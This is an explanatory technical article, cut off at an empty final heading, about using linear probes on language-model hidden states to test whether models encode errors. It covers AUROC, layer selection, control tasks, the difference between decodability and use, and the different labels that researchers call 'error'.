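# Linear probes as tests of whether a language model encodes an error signal

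## Hidden states, linear probes and the claim that an error is encoded

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes between reading its input text and producing its next word. The model itself does not change during this training. If the probe can tell from the activations alone that a line of reasoning contains a mistake, or that an answer is wrong, researchers often conclude that the model has encoded the error. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) calls success with a linear probe "the standard operationalisation of the claim that the model has encoded a feature", where a feature is a property that the model represents internally.

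Researchers are interested in such signals because a language model's wrong answers often read as confidently as its right ones. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had models solve mathematics problems step by step and state how confident they were. Confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. The problem grows when a model's output becomes its own later input. Goel and colleagues give the example of coding agents, which repeatedly edit a program, run it and react to the result, so a wrong diagnosis in the first turn constrains every later patch. Written reasoning may also reveal less as models do more of their work without writing it down, which Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports is a growing worry at the AI company Anthropic. The company found its Claude Mythos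 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at working without writing down its reasoning.

Probing began with smaller networks. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) used the word "probe" for a linear classifier fitted to one layer of a network, and compared a set of probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many points at once. The paper probed image classifiers. In one of them, ResNet-50, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of the validation images, and a probe on the last block of layers misclassified 31%.

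Alain and Bengio concluded that this improvement with depth occurs because the layers change the form of the information, making it easier for a simple classifier to pick out. The layers can't add information about the category that the input lacked, since each computes its output from the layer before. Similarly, the line "3 × 5 = 16" already contains everything needed to find the mistake, and a probe tests whether the model's computation has put that fact into a form that a weighted sum can recover. Even a clear improvement with depth may not come from training. In a small digit-recognition network with random, untrained weights, the probes' test error still fell from 8% to 2% along the layers.

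Belinkov distinguishes two models in the probing framework. The original model *f* maps an input *x* to an output, and *f*ₗ(*x*) is its internal representation of *x* at layer *l*. The probing classifier *g* maps *f*ₗ(*x*) to some property *z*, and is trained on a dataset that pairs inputs with values of *z*. The probe's score depends on both models and on the datasets used for each. For an error probe, *f* is a language model, *f*ₗ(*x*) is a hidden state, and *z* is a yes-or-no error label such as "this answer is wrong" or "the context contains a false step".

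### The residual stream and the hidden state

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector at each token position as a residual stream: every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. After ℓ layers, the stream at token *t* is therefore a running total,

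h(ℓ, t) = e(t) + u(1, t) + u(2, t) + … + u(ℓ, t),

where e(t) is the embedding and u(k, t) is what layer *k* added. The value h(ℓ, t) is the hidden state at layer ℓ and token *t*.

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, copies information from the streams of other tokens, and in models that generate text it copies only from earlier tokens. The second, a small feed-forward network called the MLP, then works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the hidden state at the last token into scores for every possible next token. This description leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each part. Elhage and colleagues fold most of it into the neighbouring weights.

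The additive structure matters for probing in two ways. First, what one layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so a probe at layer 20 may detect something that layer 5 added. Second, the individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole stream, and the matrices that interact with it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. If the stream encodes "error", it is therefore more likely to do so along a combination of many coordinates than in a single one.

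Even a small model produces many hidden states. Qwen3-4B, an open model used in several error-probing experiments, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. A 100-token prompt gives 3,700 hidden states, counting the embeddings as layer 0.

### The probe and its training

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of a hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the resulting score *s* into a probability between 0 and 1:

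p(error) = σ(w·h + b).

For example, a hidden state might have three coordinates, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and a probe might have weights w = (0.8, −0.4, 0) and constant b = −1. Multiplying each coordinate by its weight gives 1.6, 0.4 and 0, which add up to 2.0. Adding b gives a score of 1.0, and σ(1.0) ≈ 0.73, so the probe assigns a probability of 73% to an error. The third coordinate has no influence because its weight is zero. The points with a score of zero form a plane (a hyperplane in higher dimensions), and the probe assigns an error probability above one half to every point on one side of it.

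Training means finding w and *b* from examples with known labels. Researchers first standardise the hidden states, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and then fit a regularised logistic regression. The version that Yuan and colleagues used minimises

−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (1/2C) ‖w‖²,

where *N* is the number of examples, *y* is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and *C* is a constant that they set to 0.1. The sum charges the probe for putting low probability on the true label. If the hidden state in the worked example does come from an error, the charge is −log 0.73 = 0.31; if it comes from an error-free case, the charge is −log 0.27 = 1.31. The last term is a penalty on large weights, and a smaller *C* makes it heavier. Without it the problem may have no solution at all. When some flat boundary splits the training examples perfectly,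 multiplying the weights by ever larger numbers pushes every probability closer to 0 or 1, and the loss keeps falling forever.

This loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum, as Alain and Bengio point out for probes of this type. Two researchers who use the same hidden states, labels and penalty will get the same probe. Fitting adjusts only w and *b*, so it does not change the model.

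### AUROC

The usual measure of an error probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen error example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen error-free one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

Suppose a probe scores three error examples 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two clean examples 0.5 and 0.2. Pairing each error with each clean example gives six pairs. The errors at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than both clean examples, which accounts for four pairs. The error at 0.4 scores higher than the clean example at 0.2 but lower than the one at 0.5. The error scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

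AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not require a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.6 would catch two of the three errors with no false alarms, while a threshold of 0.3 would catch all three and also flag one clean example; the AUROC is 0.83 in either case. AUROC is also harder to inflate than plain accuracy when one label is more common. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 35% of problems correctly, so a probe that called every solution incorrect would be right 65% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5.

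For the larger Qwen2.5-3B, confidence ratings alone distinguished wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.67, so they carried some information despite the similar averages. The probe reached 0.95 on the same 200 problems. When Yuan and colleagues used only the first step of each solution, a classifier based on the words of that step scored 0.59 and a probe on the hidden state scored 0.79. The probe's 95% interval runs from 0.63 to 0.84, and its lower end is not far above the text classifier's score.

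### Choosing a token and a layer, and testing on new examples

A probe needs one vector per example, but the model produces one for every token at every layer. Researchers commonly use the last token, because attention only reaches backwards and so only the last position can draw on the whole text. The model also predicts the next token from that position. Goel and colleagues tried both this and averaging the hidden states over all tokens, reasoning that some models may spread the signal over many positions. It also matters where the text stops, because a probe at the end of the question can only pick up what precedes the answer, while a probe at the end of a finished solution can draw on the whole solution.

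*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes two common ways to choose which layer to probe. One is a rule of thumb that the middle layers are richest in information, since they sit between those that process the input and those that produce the output. The other is a sweep, in which researchers train a probe at every layer and keep the best. A sweep suits the property being probed better but takes more computation. The best of 36 noisy scores also tends to be high partly by chance, so choosing the layer by its score on the test examples and then reporting that score will overstate the result.

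Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, avoids choosing a probe's settings on the same tasks used to score it. He gave Qwen3-4B 444 programming tasks and took the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. He then trained probes on these states to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass the task's tests. He set aside a random fifth of the tasks, used only the rest to standardise the data and choose the layer (from the last eight) and the penalty, and scored the finished probe once on the tasks he had set aside. Over 50 such random splits, the average AUROC was 0.881. Layer 30 was chosen in 16 splits and layer 29 in 13, but the eight layers scored so similarly that the choice made little difference.

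Probe scores can change considerably on new examples. Yuan and colleagues chose layers by cross-validation on 100 problems, training on four fifths of them and scoring the remaining fifth, with each fifth held out in turn. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the score fell from 0.92 in cross-validation to 0.72 on 200 new problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.70 to 0.81. The 0.95 in their abstract is for Qwen2.5-3B, which was the only one of the five models tested on new problems to score above 0.86 on them.

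Low probe scores at every layer would not show that the signal is absent. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026) describes a detector that also uses how the residual stream changes from layer to layer. It beat single-layer probes by up to 21% in selection accuracy on reasoning benchmarks it was not trained on.

### Separable and decodable

A given set of points is linearly separable when one flat boundary puts every point on its correct side. A property is linearly decodable when a linear probe predicts it better than chance on examples outside its training set, so decodability, unlike separability, is a claim about new data. Goel and colleagues treat the two as the same. Alain and Bengio describe degrees of linear separability but measure them by the error on validation images, which is closer to decodability as defined here.

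With enough coordinates, a linear probe can separate its training examples perfectly even if their labels are arbitrary. A straight line can split three points in a plane under any labelling, provided the points do not all lie on one line. This does not hold for four points, because no straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. In general, a flat boundary in *d* dimensions can split any *d* + 1 points under any labelling, as long as the points have no special alignment. Di Cicco had 444 tasks and 2,560 coordinates, so a boundary that puts all 444 on their correct side almost certainly exists, and one would almost certainly exist even if he had set the labels by tossing a coin. A perfect fit to the training examples is therefore no evidence about the model.

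A signal can be decodable even if a probe does not separate the outcomes perfectly. On the new tasks, Di Cicco's probes had an AUROC of 0.881, which means they ranked about one in eight pairs with different outcomes in the wrong order. They still predicted the outcome much better than chance, which would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

### What "encoded" can mean

The statement that a model encodes an error can stand for three different claims, and each asks for more evidence than the one before.

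The most modest claim is that the error is linearly decodable from some hidden state. A held-out AUROC well above 0.5 directly supports this claim. Decodability always depends on the kind of classifier. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a framework for auditing benchmarks, defines it for a representation together with a family of readouts and a tolerated level of error, and notes that a nonlinear readout may succeed where a linear one fails.

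A stronger claim is that the model represents the error as a direction, a unit vector in activation space along which hidden states shift when an error is present. Every trained probe has a direction, its weights divided by their length, which is (0.89, −0.45, 0) in the worked example. Even a probe fitted to random labels has one, so the existence of a direction is not evidence for this claim. The direction must be a property of the model and appear again with other examples and other tasks. The claim is a special case of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent features as directions in activation space.

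The strongest claim is that the model uses the error signal, so that changing the signal would change what the model goes on to compute. A probe alone provides little evidence for this claim. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a variable may be decodable from a network without affecting its behaviour. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* proves that this is possible with a simple construction in which a readout recovers one variable from the representation but the output depends only on another, so altering the first leaves the output unchanged. Evidence for use has to come from interventions on the hidden states.

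Writers disagree about what "represented" means. Hu and colleagues call information "represented" if it is decodable, which is the weakest of the claims above. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort how neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists use the term "representation" into three levels: a state carries information, the state holds it in a usable form, or the system uses it. Linear decodability is their standard example of the second level. They add that the later levels are not necessarily more correct, and that a state that meets a later level does not necessarily meet the earlier ones.

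Experiments show that a probe can recover information that a model's answer does not reflect. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials in which a language model wrote the wrong one of several candidate values. A linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right value 74% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both this pattern and its reverse in networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes accurately read the count from the parts of the representation that belong to the objects, but replacing the values there with those from another image no longer changed the network's answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap changed the answer, although probes recovered little of the count.

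## What the label "error" can mean

A probe is trained only on hidden states and labels, so a high score can show only that the hidden states carry information about whatever the label records. Researchers use the word "error" for several labels. Suppose a model works out 3 × 5 + 4 by writing "3 × 5 = 16" and then "16 + 4 = 19". Both steps are false, but the mistakes cancel out and the answer is right. This solution counts as an error if the label records false steps, but not if it records wrong answers. Under the grading instructions in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a physics solution is faulty if any step contains a genuine error, whatever its final answer.

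Five labels are common in this research:

| What the label records | Where the hidden state comes from | What a high score on new examples could show |
|---|---|---|
| A statement or step in the text is false | The end of that text | The model distinguishes false text from true text |
| The model's finished answer is wrong | The end of the answer | Knowledge of a mistake, or a more general doubt |
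| An option in a multiple-choice question is right or wrong | The end of the option, or just before the answer | An evaluation of the options, or the model's coming choice |
| The answer the model is about to write will be wrong | The end of the question | A forecast, often of difficulty |
| The model can no longer recover after this step | Each step of the reasoning | Information about the model's own prospects |

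### A false statement or step in the text

This label marks an error that is already in the text, usually written by someone other than the model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and sums such as "13+71=84". A logistic probe takes the hidden state at the last token and predicts whether the statement is true. A probe that succeeds on this label comes closest to showing that the model knows about an error, provided that the label doesn't coincide with something simpler.

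*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks whether wording alone explains the success of a well-known set of true/false probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. A classifier given only the wording of the statements is close to chance on most of their datasets, so wording alone does not explain it. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, probes on models with 13 and 70 billion parameters both classified Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, compared with 49% for the wording classifier.

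The result was very different when the training set contained only "larger than" statements and the test set only "smaller than" statements. Accuracy fell to 7% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Since 7% is far worse than guessing, the smaller model's probe must have picked up something that reverses between the two datasets. A likely candidate is whether the first number is bigger, which makes "x is larger than y" true and "x is smaller than y" false. In the first dataset, "true" and "the first number is bigger" are the same label, so a probe could not learn to distinguish them from that dataset alone, however large it was.

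*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one reason a model might track whether the text it reads is true. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, distinguishing them helps the model predict what comes next. A one-layer transformer trained on text with this pattern first memorised individual facts and later came to separate true from false linearly. On this account, the signal reflects the kind of text the model is reading and need not reflect the model's own mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that probes could detect planted false steps almost perfectly but barely predicted whether the final answer would be wrong.

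### A wrong final answer

Yuan and colleagues labelled a solution as an error when its final answer did not match the reference answer, and took the hidden state at the solution's last token. Any mistake has happened by then, so the probe could in principle be detecting the mistake itself. But it could also score well by using other features that tend to accompany wrong answers, such as the solution's length or the problem's difficulty. The model may encode general uncertainty about its answer without encoding which step went wrong, or that any step did.

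A different label can remove some of these cues. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, had three small models answer trivia questions and then appended "True" or "False" to each answer. Their label is whether the appended word fits, as "True" does after a correct answer and "False" does after a wrong one. They balanced the four combinations, so the answer alone carries no information about the label. For example, even if long answers are usually wrong, length doesn't help predict the label, because "True" and "False" each follow half of the wrong answers and half of the correct ones.

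A nonlinear probe could beat chance without using the model's internal representation of whether the answer is correct, although Bhandari and colleagues conclude otherwise. It could learn that the appended word is usually right when it is "True" after a short answer or "False" after a long one. A linear probe could not learn this if the hidden state only held the answer's length along one direction and the appended word along another. The two right combinations would lie at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line can separate them from the other two. A linear probe could use this pattern only if the model had already combined the answer and the word.

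The study's main probes are nonlinear and had AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.76 on new questions from the trivia dataset used for training. The best linear probes had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.71. These lower scores are arguably better evidence that the models had related the word to the answer.

Nonlinear probes trained on the relabelled data also beat probes with the ordinary right/wrong label in five of six comparisons on two other question datasets. On the original dataset, the ordinary label did better for two of the three models. The two kinds of probe used hidden states from different tokens, so the label may not account for the whole difference.

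### The options of a multiple-choice question

The wrong options in a multiple-choice question are there by design. A probe that distinguishes them from the right option shows that the model has evaluated the options. The model makes an error only if it then picks a wrong one.

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes of this kind on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used 2,365 four-option school science questions from the ARC-Easy dataset. They took the hidden state at the line break after each option and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether that option was correct. They held out a tenth of the data for testing and kept all four options of a question on the same side of the split. The probes were weak in early layers, improved through the middle of the network and stayed strong to the end.

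Wong and colleagues then applied the same probes, without retraining, to questions about colours. A typical question tells the model that an object is white and asks what colour it is. In the middle and late layers of both models, the AUROC was 1.0 and the correct option always scored highest. However, the correct option is also the only one mentioned in the question, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting that match rather than a judgement of correctness. Wong and colleagues raise this concern themselves and trained on science questions partly to avoid it, but the perfect scores on the colour questions do not rule it out.

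The paper's label is also ambiguous. Its formal definition assigns a 1 to the correct option, but in the description of training, the probe predicts which option the model will select. A probe for the correct option could reveal that the model is about to make a mistake, whereas a probe for the model's selection would predict the wrong option without indicating that it is wrong.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) show in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* that how much this matters depends on the questions. They trained two linear probes on the same hidden states, one to predict the correct option and the other the model's choice. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set from the same collection as ARC-Easy, the probe for the correct option agreed with the model's choice on about 98% of questions. The ambiguity in Wong and colleagues' label therefore probably affects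 few of their examples. On TruthfulQA, whose questions test truthfulness, agreement was only 62%. Qwen2.5-7B answered 59% of these questions correctly, while the probe for the correct option was right on 80%.

Park and colleagues interpret the difference as knowledge that the model encodes but does not use. Some of it may instead come from the probe's training, since the probe, unlike the model, is trained on the correct answers. Their largest gain, 29 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, is on questions about age stereotypes from the BBQ benchmark. The right answer to these questions is "undetermined" about half the time, but Llama rarely chooses that option. A probe can learn from its training examples that the option is often right, whatever the model encodes about the individual question.

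Wong and colleagues also trained a probe to identify the winning option after the model had read all four. When they shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order, they could still decode the winning option's position from the middle layers right after the last option. They could decode the letter the model should write only later, near the point where it answers. "Which option wins" can therefore mean either the option's position or its letter, and a probe can succeed on one and fail on the other at the same token.

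### An answer that does not exist yet

A probe that succeeds before the model has written any answer must be predicting an error rather than detecting one already made. Di Cicco's probes on programming tasks do this, and so, in effect, does the first-step probe of Yuan and colleagues. They call its signal "hidden error awareness" but also report that it is present before any error appears in the text.

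Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested such forecasts on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model answered, and then checked the answer. Their probe is a mean difference: the average hidden state for questions the model got right minus the average for those it got wrong. A new question's score is its position along that direction. They chose the layer on 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and trained the probe on other TriviaQA questions. Then they tested it on TriviaQA and five other datasets.

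For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on question-text embeddings from a separate OpenAI model. This classifier does not use the hidden states of the answering model. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe on hidden states | Classifier on question text |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
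| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, and a version with boosted decision trees beat the probe for all six. The probe's success on TriviaQA alone therefore doesn't show that the hidden states hold anything beyond what the question's text reveals. The evidence is stronger on the next four datasets, where the probe beat the logistic text classifier in 23 of 24 comparisons. On GSM8K, neither method did much better than chance.

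The probe seems to forecast something close to confidence. Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, and these questions had even lower scores than those the model tried to answer and got wrong. Among the birth-year questions Mistral 7B answered correctly, those with the highest scores included the ones about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. But the question about A. A. Milne also had a high score, although the model gave his birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. If the direction encoded the error itself, that question should have scored low.

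Confidence about a question depends partly on the question's difficulty. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used competition problems whose difficulty for humans was measured from student results. Linear probes applied before the first word of the answer predicted this difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate on the same problems less well, with a correlation of 0.40 to 0.64.

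The two targets are nevertheless distinct. For GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than human difficulty did. The forecast of its success rate also became less accurate when the model reasoned for longer, with the correlation falling from 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.40 at the highest. A forecast would be expected to become less accurate in this way, because the outcome of a longer solution can depend more on what happens after the probe is applied.

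### The step at which recovery is lost

A model may give a wrong final answer because the problem is beyond it, because it took one bad step, or because it was unlucky on that attempt. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested whether hidden states distinguish these cases. They collected 144,000 solutions to hard mathematics problems from each of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and sorted the wrong ones using rollouts. A rollout cuts a solution off after some step and lets the model continue from there. They ran 8 rollouts from about every second step, and 16 from some of those steps, and recorded how often the model reached the correct answer.

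Let V(t) be the probability of reaching the correct answer from the first *t* steps, with t = 0 for the bare problem. The best reachable value at step *t* is the highest such probability at that step or any later one in the same solution:

V\*(t) = max V(t′) over all t′ ≥ t.

Recovery is lost at the first step where V\*(t), the highest rollout success rate from step t onward, is at most 0.1. Suppose rollouts from steps 0 to 5 succeed at rates of 0.625, 0.5, 0, 0.375, 0 and 0. V\*(t) is then 0.625, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375, 0 and 0, so recovery is lost at step 4. It isn't lost at step 2, where every rollout failed, because rollouts from step 3 succeed at a rate of 0.375. A rate of at most 0.1 means no successes if there are 8 rollouts per step, and at most one if there are 16.

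A wrong solution counts as a capability gap if V\* is at or below 0.1 from the start. If V\* falls to that level partway through, the solution is a lost-recovery case, which the paper calls a PIT. If V\* stays above 0.1 throughout, the solution is a near miss. Of the 8B model's wrong solutions, about 53% were capability gaps, 38% were lost-recovery cases and 9% were near misses.

The step after which a model can no longer recover may not be the first false step, because a model can make a mistake and later correct it. The label also depends on what the model would do next, so another model could recover from the same text. A probe that predicted this label would show that the hidden states carry information about the model's own chance of recovering, which is different from identifying a particular mistake or predicting how hard the problem is.

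Subhnil and colleagues first trained a probe on hidden states to predict the usual label, whether the final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The hidden states improved on the text features, but by less than 0.05, the smallest improvement the researchers had decided in advance to count.

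They then examined which wrong solutions this probe missed by giving them at least a 50% chance of being correct. For the 8B model, it missed 81% of lost-recovery cases, 80% of capability gaps and 47% of near misses. After the researchers controlled for solution length, problem difficulty and two other variables, lost-recovery cases were still 12.5 percentage points more likely to be missed than near misses. For the 4B model, the difference was only 3.7 points. A monitor built on this probe would therefore be worst at catching the failures that another attempt from the same point is least likely to fix.

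A second probe on the same hidden states ranked the two kinds of case in the opposite order. Its label for wrong solutions was the success rate of the rollouts instead of the final outcome. At 8B, the first probe gave a random lost-recovery case a higher chance of being correct than a random near miss 76% of the time, and the second did so 40% of the time. The probes also differed in their training schedule, in how heavily each step counted during training, and in whether they could use later steps to score an earlier one, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the label. But the label probably matters a great deal, since a near miss by definition still has successful rollouts at the last point tested, and the second probe learned to predict the rollout success rate.

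Finding the step where recovery is lost proved harder. That step typically comes about 70% to 75% of the way through a solution, so Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that always guesses a fixed fraction of the solution's length. On 2,289 new lost-recovery cases from the 4B model, the rule came within two steps of the right one 46.9% of the time. A probe trained to find the step did so 46.3% of the time on average and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five such probes gave a gain of 2.6 percentage points under one way of weighting the training loss and no clear gain under the other. For the 8B model, the only probe tested scored 43%, compared with 50% for the rule.

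These results don't show that the hidden states lack the information. The labels are noisy because they rest on a few rollouts per step, which Subhnil and colleagues consider the main limitation. Because of an indexing problem, the hidden state used for the final step also came from an earlier step in about half of the solutions.

The probes described here are small transformers, not linear probes. Each processes the hidden states of many steps together, and the one trained on final answers has more than 15 million parameters. Its AUROC of 0.81 is therefore not evidence that the correctness of the answer is linearly decodable from these states, or that it lies along a single direction. Only one classifier in the study ends in a logistic regression. It distinguishes capability gaps from lost-recovery cases using features from transcoders, which are separate networks that re-express the activity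 of a model's MLPs as a much longer list of mostly inactive features. At 8B, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.72 with these features and 0.65 with ordinary hidden states. The best baseline without access to the model's internal states reached 0.67.

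## Why the classifier is kept linear

A more powerful classifier than a linear probe, such as the small transformers that Subhnil and colleagues trained, will often score higher on the same hidden states, but it may do so by working out the error itself. Suppose a hidden state held the text "3 × 5 = 16" in some scrambled form, with no sign of whether the equation is true. A large enough network, trained on enough equations, could unscramble the text, multiply 3 by 5 and compare the result with 16, and so detect an error that the model had not detected.

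A neural network used as the classifier could learn to multiply and spot wrong equations itself, even if the language model doesn't encode an error signal. Testing on new equations wouldn't reveal this, because the network would get those right too. Researchers therefore limit the classifier to a weighted sum, which is about the simplest computation it could use. They also choose linear probes because later layers begin by taking weighted sums of the hidden state too, and because they can add the probe's weight vector to the hidden states to see what changes.

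### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech (one of 45 tags) from the hidden states of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Cat" might always be tagged as a verb, for example. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

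| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large network did equally well on the real task, but the network also learned nearly all the random tags. Its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo because it could have reached much of that score by memorising each word's usual tag. The linear probe also memorised a good deal. Size matters too, since the network with only ten hidden units was as accurate as the large one and far more selective. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not help.

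The pattern holds in newer models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, for a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and for its grammatical form, such as the past tense. Small networks predicted the base form more accurately than linear probes did, but on average the linear probes were more selective on both tasks.

Control tasks are less useful for error probes. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend them to whole sentences. Words recur, so a probe that has memorised the tag for "cat" can reuse it in the test set, but most solutions to a mathematics problem occur only once. If researchers gave each solution a random label, no probe could predict the labels of new solutions. Every probe would have a control accuracy of about 50%, so selectivity would not distinguish a linear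 probe from a large network.

### What a linear probe shares with the model

Every attention head and MLP in a transformer starts by multiplying the normalised hidden state by a matrix. A single neuron in an MLP computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function. Apart from the nonlinear function, this is the same computation that a linear probe performs. If a linear probe can recover an error signal, a single neuron in the next layer could respond to it too.

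A model could also use a signal that only a nonlinear probe can recover. An MLP has a hidden layer, so the next layer could extract such a signal and write the result into the residual stream. Linear decodability means roughly that a later layer could use the signal without first having to compute it.

A linear score also has a practical advantage. Because the hidden state is a sum of what the layers have added, the score is a sum too:

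w·h(ℓ, t) = w·e(t) + w·u(1, t) + w·u(2, t) + … + w·u(ℓ, t).

If the term w·u(5, t) is large, layer 5 contributed much of the signal. A nonlinear score doesn't split up in this way.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used this property to study Othello-GPT, a small transformer. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) had trained it, in *Emergent World Representations*, to predict legal moves in Othello from the list of moves so far. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for "this square is empty" and compared it with what the first layer's attention heads add to the residual stream after a move. The two were almost opposite, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. The model thus computes which squares are empty by recording which ones the players have used.

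Either kind of probe can guide edits to the model's internal board, but a linear probe makes them much simpler because the edit can use the probe's direction. Li and colleagues used a nonlinear probe, which has no single direction, so they adjusted each hidden state with several steps of gradient descent until the probe's output matched the board they wanted. Nanda and colleagues used a linear probe and added a fixed vector at every layer. Both teams then checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the edited board. When the edit changed the colour of a disc, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average with the gradient method and 0.10 with the fixed vector, compared with 2.72 without any edit.

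### An error as a mismatch

Linearity matters more for errors than for most other properties, because an error is often a mismatch between two values, such as the answer the model writes and the right answer. Let each value, *a* and *b*, be either 1 or −1, and let the label be "error" when they differ. Suppose the hidden state holds *a* along one direction and *b* along another. A linear probe then computes a score

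s = w₁a + w₂b + c.

The scores of the two error cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), add up to 2c, and so do the scores of the two error-free cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). No choice of weights can classify all four cases correctly, because that would require positive scores for both errors, which makes 2c positive, and negative scores for both error-free cases, which makes 2c negative.

A linear probe can still get three of the four cases right. For example, a − b − 1 is positive only for (1, −1), which gives an accuracy of 75% if the four cases are equally common. But its AUROC is exactly 0.5, because the error at (1, −1) scores higher than both error-free cases and the error at (−1, 1) scores lower than both. The AUROC is also 0.5 for any other weights, because the scores of the errors and of the error-free cases are both symmetrical around the probe's constant term, *c*.

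A network with two hidden units solves the problem easily. It can compute

max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a),

which is 2 when the values differ and 0 when they match. The network would succeed even if the model had never compared the two values.

Now suppose the model computes the comparison and stores the result as a third coordinate, −ab, which is 1 for a mismatch and −1 for a match. A linear probe with weights (0, 0, 1) then classifies every case correctly. In this idealised case, a linear probe succeeds only if the model has made the comparison, which is a good reason to prefer it. With real data, a linear probe can beat chance even if the model hasn't made the comparison. For example, if the model makes most of its errors when *b* = 1, perhaps because those problems are harder, the probe can use *b* alone.

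### Two digits and a comparison

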